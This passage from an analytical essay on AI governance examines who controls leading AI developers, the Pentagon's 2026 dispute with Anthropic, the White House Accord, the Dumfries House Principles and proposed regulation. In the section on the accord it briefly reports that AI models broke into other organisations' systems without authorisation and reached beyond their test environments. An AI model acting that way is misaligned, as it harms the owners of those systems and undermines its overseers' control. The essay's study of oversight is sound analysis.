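The index also treats every firm as independent, which is a problem when one firm owns part of another. Using Epoch AI's median estimates of compute use, the index for the five developers is about 2,219. If Google DeepMind and Anthropic counted as one firm, it would be about 3,223. The higher figure is misleading because Google doesn't control Anthropic, but the lower one leaves out all the ties between them. Publishing both would at least show how much the index depends on whether the two count as one firm.

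### Decision-making power: counting votes that matter

For each decision about training, releasing, using or stopping a model, an assessor should find out who can give the order, who can veto it and who can remove those people. In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive or a subordinate approves a release. Shareholders can therefore influence a release only indirectly, by voting to replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive.

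When people decide by vote, the number of votes each person holds can be a poor guide to their power. The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter's support decides the outcome. To calculate it, an assessor lists every combination of voters that can win, then counts how many would lose without a given voter. That voter's score is this count divided by the sum of the counts for all voters.

Suppose A has 49 votes, B has 26 and C has 25, and a proposal needs more than half of the 100 votes.

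| Winning combination | Votes | Decisive voters |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 75 | A and B |
| A and C | 74 | A and C |
| B and C | 51 | B and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | None |

Each of the three voters is decisive twice, for a total of six, so each scores one third. A has almost twice as many votes as C but no more power, because any two voters can outvote the third.

Now suppose A has 51 votes, B has 25 and C has 24. A can win alone, and no combination can win without A. A is decisive in all four winning combinations and B and C in none, so A scores 1 and the others score 0. Gaining two votes took A from a third of the power to all of it. The record should therefore give exact voting shares around the halfway mark, rather than a phrase such as "about half".

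The index treats all combinations as equally likely, but among real voters they seldom are. If B and C are siblings who always vote together, A's 49 votes cannot affect the outcome. An assessor who knows of such an alliance should count its members as one voter.

### Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta is the simplest case. In its annual report for 2024, the company warned investors that its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, could control the outcome of shareholder votes because he held a majority of the voting power, mostly through shares with ten votes each. His Banzhaf score in an ordinary shareholder vote is therefore 1, and every other shareholder's is 0. He is also chairman and chief executive, so he can approve a release and replace any director who objects to it.

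OpenAI separates ownership from control. When it reorganised in October 2025, it announced that its non-profit foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If each share carried one vote and the employees and other investors voted as a bloc, each of the three would score one third, as in the first example. But the foundation received the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so it scores 1 on that decision despite having the smallest stake. Later share sales will have changed the percentages, but not necessarily the foundation's right.

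O'Brien describes OpenAI as "technically under the control of a nonprofit", which suggests that formal control may not amount to control in practice. A non-profit has no shareholders who can vote out its directors, so the record also needs to state who chooses the foundation's board and whether the same people sit on the company's board. Outsiders have found it hard to intervene. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. In May 2026 a judge dismissed the case because a jury had found that Musk filed it too late.

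Anthropic's arrangements are the most complicated. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of ordinary shares and offered only one to the public. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario Amodei and six other people, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. On general shareholder matters, Founder LLC scores 1 and public investors score 0, regardless of how many there are or how much they paid.

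Director elections follow different rules. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. If overruling the trust requires both groups, and each votes as a bloc, each scores one half on that decision. The founders therefore score 1 on one question and one half on another, so a single number for "founder control" would be wrong for at least one of the questions.

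The index also leaves out what happens inside Founder LLC. If its seven members had equal votes and decided by majority, each would score one seventh. If one member could block any decision, that person would have much more power than the others. The structure does protect long-term research from investors who want quick profits. Without it, a majority of shareholders could order the company to drop an expensive precaution, but it only protects the precaution if the founders want it themselves.

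### The US government's power over Anthropic

Governments can also overrule a developer. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic change the terms on which it supplied its Claude models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail, and the two sides agree on most of the facts.

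American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department allowed many military uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

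On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to deal with sabotage by adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

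Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the defence department and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. A few days later he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next morning Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

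A record of who holds power should list the right to forbid a use separately from the ability to prevent it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The contract supports this to some extent, since it prohibited two uses. But once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the department's prompts, change the model or switch it off. It could refuse to supply the next model, but it could not enforce its terms on the current one.

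The government's best evidence for a veto was Michael's sworn declaration about a meeting in December 2025. He stated that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. If so, a commander might have had to wait for a company's answer during an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. The government also had a reasonable point about democracy, because voters can remove a president but not a software company's executives. The court accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, but objected to the much wider penalties.

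On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the law on supply chain risks. Anthropic had also challenged its designation under a different statute in a federal appeals court in Washington, but lost by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in mid-November.

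Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If the ruling stands, other developers may comply without being threatened, and a record of public disputes would miss this.

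The dispute also shows why Dahl's measure needs a separate calculation for each decision. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions when the department asked, so the department had considerable power over those. It had little power over the last two, which Anthropic kept even though it stood to lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Anthropic's capability probably gave it some protection. Within weeks of the ban, officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

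Whether the government dominates Anthropic depends partly on whether anyone can stop the Secretary from punishing it at will. One court has stopped the Secretary and another declined to, so the answer should be recorded as "disputed" until the litigation ends.

### An extract from a record

Part of a record of holdings for Anthropic in late November 2026 might look like this. The last column lists details an assessor should look for next.

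| Holding | Holder | Who could remove or overrule the holder | Next detail to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute equivalent to 0.84–1.72 million H100s (December 2025) | Anthropic, mostly as a tenant | Cloud suppliers, within their contracts | Notice periods |
| Up to $10 billion of further financing | Anthropic, on request | Google, if Anthropic fails to meet the conditions | Text of the conditions |
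| 50.1% of votes on general matters | Founder LLC | No combination of other shareholders | Voting rule among the seven members |
| Election of most directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Founders and employees together | Who chooses the trustees |
| Supply of models to the US military | Anthropic, before the ban | Secretary of Defense, subject to the courts | Result of the request for a rehearing |

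Only the first row is an estimate. The next three come from documents that Anthropic had to publish to sell shares, and the last comes from court files. A similar table for a private company would have many more gaps. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, said it had not decided on timing, and had not yet disclosed how much money it was making.

### What a record can miss

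Formal powers can fail when somebody tries to use them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By any voting index, the directors had all the power over that decision, and neither the employees nor Microsoft had a vote on the board. But nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was chief executive again within five days. A share register would not have shown the influence of the employees or Microsoft, though an assessor could have guessed at it from how easily they could leave and how much OpenAI depended on them.

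Dependence on suppliers has a similar effect. A cloud company that provides most of a developer's compute may be able to influence its decisions without a vote, because the developer will be reluctant to upset it. Contracts can limit this influence by guaranteeing supply for years, or increase it by making the developer keep paying for capacity even when a better supplier is available. It is hard to tell which applies from the size of a contract, which is often public. The termination terms are more useful, but companies usually try to keep them secret.

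Other information is harder to obtain. Nobody reports smuggled chips, and Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of the world's compute to unnamed "other" owners. It also attributes some data centres to a technology company when outside investors own part of them. A developer may have good reasons to conceal an unreleased model or the location of a data centre, since thieves and hostile states would want that information. The record could have a confidential part for a regulator and a public part. The public part should at least list the subjects that the confidential part covers, so that readers know what is being withheld.

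Even a complete record of market shares would not measure domination. Imagine a town where two suppliers of AI for hospitals each have half the market, and any hospital can switch between them in a day. The HHI is 5,000, but a supplier that treats a hospital badly will lose it. In another town, twenty suppliers have 5% each, so the HHI is 500, but every hospital has signed a ten-year contract that lets its supplier raise prices or withdraw features at will. One company dominates each of these hospitals until the contract ends, even though the market is far less concentrated.

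## Two frameworks of late 2026 tested for principles and for power

Leading AI developers were involved in two frameworks that appeared in late 2026. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on how developers should control and audit their models. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts private talks on international affairs, published the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary principles for developing and using AI. Both texts can be assessed first on the duties they create, and then on what they would change about who holds power.

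### The White House Accord

Seven people signed the accord, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026): Trump, Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Reports that give the number as six are counting companies. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) mistakenly lists the social media platform X instead of xAI; Musk controls both. Reports also differ on whether the accord has one page or two. The second page holds the signatures, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

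"Super intelligence" in the title is Trump's new name for AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use the term. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn use it more narrowly, for AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer means it to) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
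2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The clause on hacking was clearly a response to incidents at AI companies. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

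Listed American companies use much the same structure for their financial accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. This structure could be an improvement for some AI developers, since internal audit was a weak point in the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. But listed companies must by law publish the outside auditor's opinion on their accounts, and regulators inspect the auditors' work. The accord's four layers include neither safeguard.

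The accord's only statement about future legislation is that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" into laws or regulations. It sets no date for legislation and no condition that would require it. The companies commit to the four layers whether or not a law requires them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but legally it is soft law.

### What the accord leaves to the companies

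Tom Wheeler (2026), the former communications regulator, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord's wording supports his objection, because the external auditor has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do.

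Suppose a developer designs a filter to block 60% of requests for help with biological weapons, and an auditor finds that it blocks 61%. The developer passes because the filter works as intended. A good auditor would probably add that 60% is far too low. The accord does ask for "robust" controls, but it sets no minimum that the auditor could cite, and the developer could reply that it considers 60% robust.

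The company also chooses its auditor and decides how much access to grant. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. This is odd, because the accord says the layers will give the public confidence in the technology, and a customer who can't read the audit has to trust the company's account of it.

The board committee is the accord's most interesting feature because it concerns who controls a system as well as the system itself. If a new owner bought one of the companies and filled the committee with its own managers, the company would no longer comply, even if its models stayed the same. Of the older frameworks, the Seoul commitments came closest to addressing control, but they dealt only with roles inside the company.

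How much the committee can do depends on who can remove its members. At Meta, Zuckerberg can replace any director. American stock exchanges generally judge a director's independence by ties to the company, such as a job or a large contract, so a director can count as independent and still depend on Zuckerberg for the seat. At OpenAI, the non-profit foundation can remove directors, and at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of them. All three companies could therefore use the same wording to comply with the fourth layer, while their committee members had very different protection from removal.

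The committee's powers are also uncertain. It has to "ensure" that the company fixes problems, which seems to require the authority to delay a release, since otherwise it could only ask for fixes. The accord doesn't explicitly grant that authority, so companies could reasonably disagree about whether the committee has it.

Basu's (2026) account of the day of the signing, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. If that is right, OpenAI had people who could see the danger but nobody both willing and able to overrule the executives. The fourth layer might have helped by getting the warnings to independent directors, but it would have helped much more if those directors could have halted the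 work.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The second text began in September 2026, when King Charles III invited AI leaders to a meeting at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) lists Huang, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan among the guests. The Ditchley Foundation then developed the text in confidential talks. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities.

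Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten principles. The fourth appears here in its exact words and the others in paraphrase:

1. AI is essential to driving human progress.
2. It is common sense to be prudent at the frontier of AI.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable."
5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are ultimate.
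6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work that supports human dignity.
10. AI can and should extend the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people.

Three of these principles don't call for any action. The first is a claim about AI's importance, the second describes prudence as sensible without specifying what a prudent developer would do, and the sixth defines the scope of the rest. The word "must" appears only in the principles on serving people and on human accountability.

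Each principle comes with more specific "practical implications". Thesis9, citing Politico, describes those on three subjects. When AI plays a part in the most important decisions, in fields such as health, justice, education and security, the people affected should be able to appeal to a human. Children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation by AI. Data centres may prove environmentally or politically unsustainable if companies damage the environment or build them without involving local communities.

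The right of appeal is the easiest of these to turn into checklist questions. An assessor could ask a hospital how a patient reaches a human reviewer, how long that takes and how often the reviewer changes the decision. The statement about data centres reads more like a warning to investors than a duty, because it describes what may happen to a company that ignores its neighbours.

It is harder to say who has accepted the principles. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in Ghana's New Statesman, reports that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to them, and Thesis9 refers to "signatories". According to Faisal, however, the text has no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. Attending the talks does not show that a company accepted the result, particularly since the King said the drafting had involved robust debate and some disagreement.

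The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. The foundation wants to offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices. A fair test is therefore whether someone could use the principles to judge a choice about power, rather than whether they amount to law.

### What the clause on power requires

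The fourth principle does not mention a person or an organisation, so it leaves open whose power it means and to whom the holder must answer. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, takes it to mean power over the technology and describes the principles as a guide for both companies and governments. On that reading, the principle covers both a developer's chief executive and a defence secretary who punishes a developer.

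The clause rightly targets something close to domination. Unlike UNESCO's clause on monopolies, it applies even if the holder never abuses its power. But "accountable" has at least three meanings, and the same company can be accountable in one sense but not in another.

Whether Anthropic, which took part in the talks, satisfies the clause depends on what "accountable" means. On general shareholder matters, nobody can outvote its founders' company, Founder LLC. If being accountable means having to explain oneself, Anthropic passes, because it had to describe this arrangement to investors before selling them shares. It also passes if accountability means being open to penalties, since courts and regulators can impose them. But if it means that somebody can remove or overrule the holder, Founder LLC fails on those matters. A company accused of breaching the clause would naturally prefer a meaning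 it already satisfies.

It is also unclear who would notice a breach. Thesis9 points out that no body checks whether companies live up to the principles. A patient who is refused an operation and can't reach a human reviewer will notice that something is wrong, but unaccountable power can last for years without such an obvious sign. An investor or journalist could find it in a listed company's voting rules, but would have much more trouble finding it in a private company or in a model that only its developer knows about. They could publicise a breach, but the principles give them no further step to take.

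*The Times* nicknamed the principles the "Machina Carta", after Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215. Magna Carta was far more definite about power. Under its clause 61, if the king broke the charter and did not make amends within forty days, a council of 25 barons could seize his castles and lands. This did not work for long, because John persuaded the Pope to annul the charter within three months. Precise terms can still fail when the person they restrain has a powerful ally, but these at least made it clear to everyone that John had broken the charter.

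### The two texts in one table

The first six rows cover the usual questions about a framework's duties, and the last four cover questions about power. The answers for the Dumfries House Principles concern the ten principles and the implications described above.

| Question | White House Accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | Companies that train and deploy frontier models; six signed | Companies and governments; no list of signatories |
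| How strong are its verbs? | "Committed"; voluntary | "Must" and "should"; voluntary |
| What is the unit of assessment? | A company's controls over its frontier models | AI in general |
| What triggers a duty? | Training and deployment | Highly consequential decisions, for the right of appeal; otherwise nothing definite |
| Who verifies compliance? | An internal team, an auditor the company chooses and a board committee | Nobody |
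| What remedy follows a breach? | The company fixes problems; no penalty | Appeal to a human in some decisions; no penalty |
| Does it identify who holds power? | It names the executives who signed, but not owners or controlling shareholders | No |
| Does it require disclosure of holdings? | No | No |
| Does it limit holdings? | No | It opposes unaccountable power but sets no limit |
| Does it give an outsider a veto? | No; the auditor only assesses and reports | No |

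The accord does much better on the ordinary questions. It has definite addressees and a fairly clear unit of assessment, and three groups of people check the controls. An assessor who looked only at the first six rows could reasonably prefer it to most of the older frameworks, although its lack of a penalty would still be a serious weakness.

The accord's lead nearly disappears in the last four rows. Trump compared it to "a constitution", but a constitution normally establishes who holds which powers and how others can remove those people. The accord's board committee could restrain an executive, even though the accord never discusses power as such. The Dumfries text does contain a principle about power, but that clause could leave every executive's power unchanged. A simple search for the word would therefore be misleading, because it would rank the Dumfries text above the accord.

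### What full compliance would change

If all six signatories complied fully with the accord, Anthropic would still have all five holdings listed for it in the earlier extract, from its compute to its supply of models to the US military.

The record would gain an entry for an external auditor with access to the company's controls and perhaps to unreleased models, although the auditor could not use those models for its own purposes. It would also gain an entry for the board committee, noting who can remove its members. If a company let the committee delay a release, the entry for release decisions would change too, because the chief executive could no longer make them alone. This would shift real decision-making power, but it would depend on the company's choice, not on the accord's wording.

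The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set updated safety standards and best practices. Six rival companies would then be writing standards that smaller developers might have to follow, especially if Congress later codified them. The companies have knowledge needed for such standards, and they may be quick to spot weak controls at their rivals. But full compliance with this part of the accord would still give them more influence over the rules than they had before.

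The entries for capital would stay the same. Basu mentions reports, also from the day of the signing, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. An investor who supplied all $30 billion would own about 2% of the company. A record of holdings would have to include that investor, but none of the four layers would apply to the sale.

The accord also doesn't cover some of the companies with the most AI capability. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate, Google and Meta signed, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not. Nvidia signed, but the duties concern training and deploying models, so they don't limit its power to decide which customers get scarce chips first.

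The Dumfries House Principles have no listed signatories, so the test here assumes that the six companies named as contributors complied. The right of appeal would change who can overrule an AI system in an individual case, such as a decision about a patient's treatment. But the reviewer would probably work for the hospital or other organisation that uses the system, so the patient would gain a second hearing while that organisation kept the final decision.

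Full compliance with the principle on sharing benefits and burdens might transfer a great deal of money or almost none, because "fairly" has no agreed measure. The effect of the clause on power also depends on what "accountable" means. If others must be able to remove whoever holds power, Anthropic would have to change its voting structure so that somebody could overrule Founder LLC. If a public explanation is enough, every entry could stay the same.

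### The reactions

The people who signed or welcomed these texts differed in how much they claimed for them. Amodei, whom Basu describes as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, was far more satisfied. He said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and credited the president's leadership.

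Sacks has a reasonable case. Six fierce competitors publicly accepted the same four layers and could begin work at once, whereas a law might take years. They also committed to independent checks, which go further than a promise to behave well. But accepting responsibility is different from being answerable to somebody else. The accord starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and Wheeler objects that this leaves each company to decide how much responsibility it has accepted.

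Amodei's signature is also hard to interpret. Four days earlier, Anthropic had lost its appeals court case against the government's decision to label it a supply chain risk. There is no evidence that this influenced Amodei, who had good reason to support outside audits anyway. But a company in that position depends partly on the president's goodwill, so its agreement to a voluntary pact with the president is weaker evidence of what it wants.

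Zuckerberg defended the accord as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". Both statements are plausible, and both support publishing the audits, since a report people can't see gives them little reason to be more confident in the technology.

Reactions to the Dumfries text were warmer, perhaps because its demands were smaller. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, welcomed the principles and said that developers must ensure "people are always in control", a phrase that does not specify which people. Hassabis said that the principles begin to address questions technologists cannot settle alone. By Thesis9's account, he also argued for building AI as a tool for science and progress, not as an unaccountable, autonomous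 or conscious entity. In that account, "unaccountable" describes the AI, although the fourth principle is about power. A perfectly obedient tool could still belong to someone nobody can overrule.

Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, gave the most practical response. He said that engineers now have to put the principles into practice, including by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. Naming those people would make accountability easier to check, but the record would still need to show who could dismiss them for giving an unwelcome answer.

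The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, was also pleased to see the principles. But Russell, who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, did not think companies could go on acting as though they alone decide what happens, citing recent cyber-attacks and warnings that AI could soon undermine the encryption that protects data online. He also criticised governments for courting AI companies with incentives while those companies warn about their own products. This criticism also applies to governments that host signing ceremonies, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is separately seeking a G20 agreement.

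Thesis9 makes the best argument for voluntary texts, which is that critics can quote them later. If a company welcomed the principles and then built a system with no way to appeal to a human, campaigners, journalists and regulators could point out the contradiction. METR and the Midas Project used the Seoul commitments this way.

The argument works better for the accord. A journalist could ask each of the six companies to name its external auditor and board committee members, publish the committee's terms of reference and say whether it has ever delayed a release. A refusal would be informative, because the accord says that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company challenged over the Dumfries House Principles can reply that it never signed them. That reply would be awkward for OpenAI after Osborne publicly welcomed the principles, but the company could still claim that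 its power was never unaccountable.

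## Ways to write power into a framework

The Dumfries clause on power is a poor test because each company can choose what "accountable" means. Lawmakers, developers and scholars have proposed more specific ways to change who holds power over AI, or at least what the holders can do with it. It helps to compare these proposals by asking which holding each one changes, who enforces it, what it requires people to give up, and how it could fail.

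| Proposal | Holding it changes | Enforcer | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by large developers | None directly; the state learns more about capability | State attorneys general | Paperwork | Small fines; secret reports |
| Government power to block training or release | Decision-making power | National government | Delay and testing | Officials abuse it; foreign developers carry on |
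| Authority split among several bodies | Decision-making power | Each body checks the others | Time | Nobody is answerable |
| Rights to organise, sue and obtain information | Decision-making power, one case at a time | Courts | Legal fees | Challengers lack money or evidence |
| A UN human rights resolution | None directly | National governments and courts | Depends on what states do | States do nothing |
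| Public computing power | Capability | The public body that runs it | Public money | Too small to matter, or open to dangerous uses |
| A promise to share extreme profits | Returns on capital | Courts, under a contract | Nothing until profits are extreme | The company is too strong to sue |
| Limits trained into the model | What a holder can do with its capability | The developer | Some refused requests | The developer retrains the model |

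### Duties that begin at a certain size

New York and California give the largest AI developers extra duties without redistributing what they hold. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out the law's two thresholds. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish reports on its models and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large frontier developers must also register with the state and publish a safety framework.

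California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same two thresholds but generally allows 15 days to report an incident. It caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Each state's attorney general enforces its law, and New York's attorney general announced a special enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

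A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, and less than 0.001% of the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue measures sales, not capability. A laboratory that does not release its models could have billions of dollars from investors and a very capable model but no revenue. New York would require it to report incidents but not to register or publish a safety framework. A threshold that also counted money raised from investors would cover such a laboratory.

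New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Secrecy has a purpose, since a detailed account of how a model escaped control could help somebody repeat it. But it also means that only the state receives the company's information. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help other regulators, though the public still couldn't read the reports.

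Registration could add more to a record of holdings if the state asked each company for its largest shareholders, the votes they hold and the suppliers that could cut off its computing power. Those details would fill several of the gaps that an assessor faces with a private company, while a name and address add little.

### A government veto

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a US law that would go well beyond disclosure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines its five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside each company, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the pace of progress across the industry. The proposal would shift the most power by letting the government block commercial releases, and also internal training and use, if they present "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted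 in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

The power over internal use matters because a developer can gain a great deal from a model that nobody else has seen, including help in building the next one. Amodei would therefore impose a waiting period before a developer could use a much stronger model to build its successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the wait at 60 to 90 days.

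Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a trial version of only 14 days and delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Competition explains part of the difference. If a developer is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival and waits 60 days alone, its lead shrinks to 30. The lead stays at 90 if the law makes everyone wait, so a company might sincerely support a long wait for all while adopting only a short one for itself.

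David Sacks, the White House adviser who had praised the voluntary accord, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If the required tests cost $20 million, for example, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Sacks was thinking especially of the many small custom models that businesses use.

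A law limited to frontier models would not affect most of those businesses. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. Congress would have to either exempt such models and accept their risks, or cover them and impose the costs that Sacks describes.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made a different charge of capture in September, in response to Amodei's first essay on the subject. Karpf thought the proposals all favoured Anthropic, and doubted that evaluators inside a company would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of that, would eventually apply for one. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires the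 banks to admit them and can punish the banks heavily. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

The November plan answers part of this criticism by making the evaluators compulsory. A law would still have to specify who pays them and how long they must wait before joining a company they have inspected.

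Other parts of the plan are hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic mainly wants protection. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not shield a company from lawsuits. A large company seeking protection would normally ask for a single national rule and immunity for everyone who follows it. Karpf's worry about the evaluators is therefore better supported than the claim that the whole plan is a way to keep out competitors.

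A more serious objection is that a state able to block developers is itself very powerful. The US Department of Defense punished Anthropic for refusing to allow two uses of Claude, and a court found that the government had retaliated unlawfully. If officials had held a veto over training, they might have got their way more quietly by delaying approval of the next model.

Amodei answers that blocking decisions should follow "a well-defined administrative process". The process would offer little protection without an agency separate from the departments that buy AI, written reasons, a deadline and an appeal to a court. The deadline is the hardest part to design. If models are approved automatically at the deadline, an understaffed agency will let through models that nobody has examined, but if they are blocked automatically, the agency can stop a company by doing nothing. Letting a judge order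 a decision within days would avoid both problems if the judge could understand the evidence quickly enough.

### Developers beyond the veto's reach

A national veto also does not apply to developers in other countries. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and would rely on export controls to preserve the lead. They disagree partly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent AI, which nobody knows.

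The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a looser international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so the compact could in principle cover developers that no single government can reach.

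Its central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. This could restrain a developer that planned to let AI improve itself without supervision, but, like the older clauses on human oversight, it doesn't specify which humans should have control. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September, so Parliament's records over the next year may provide some of the missing evidence on whether principles delay laws.

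### Dividing authority

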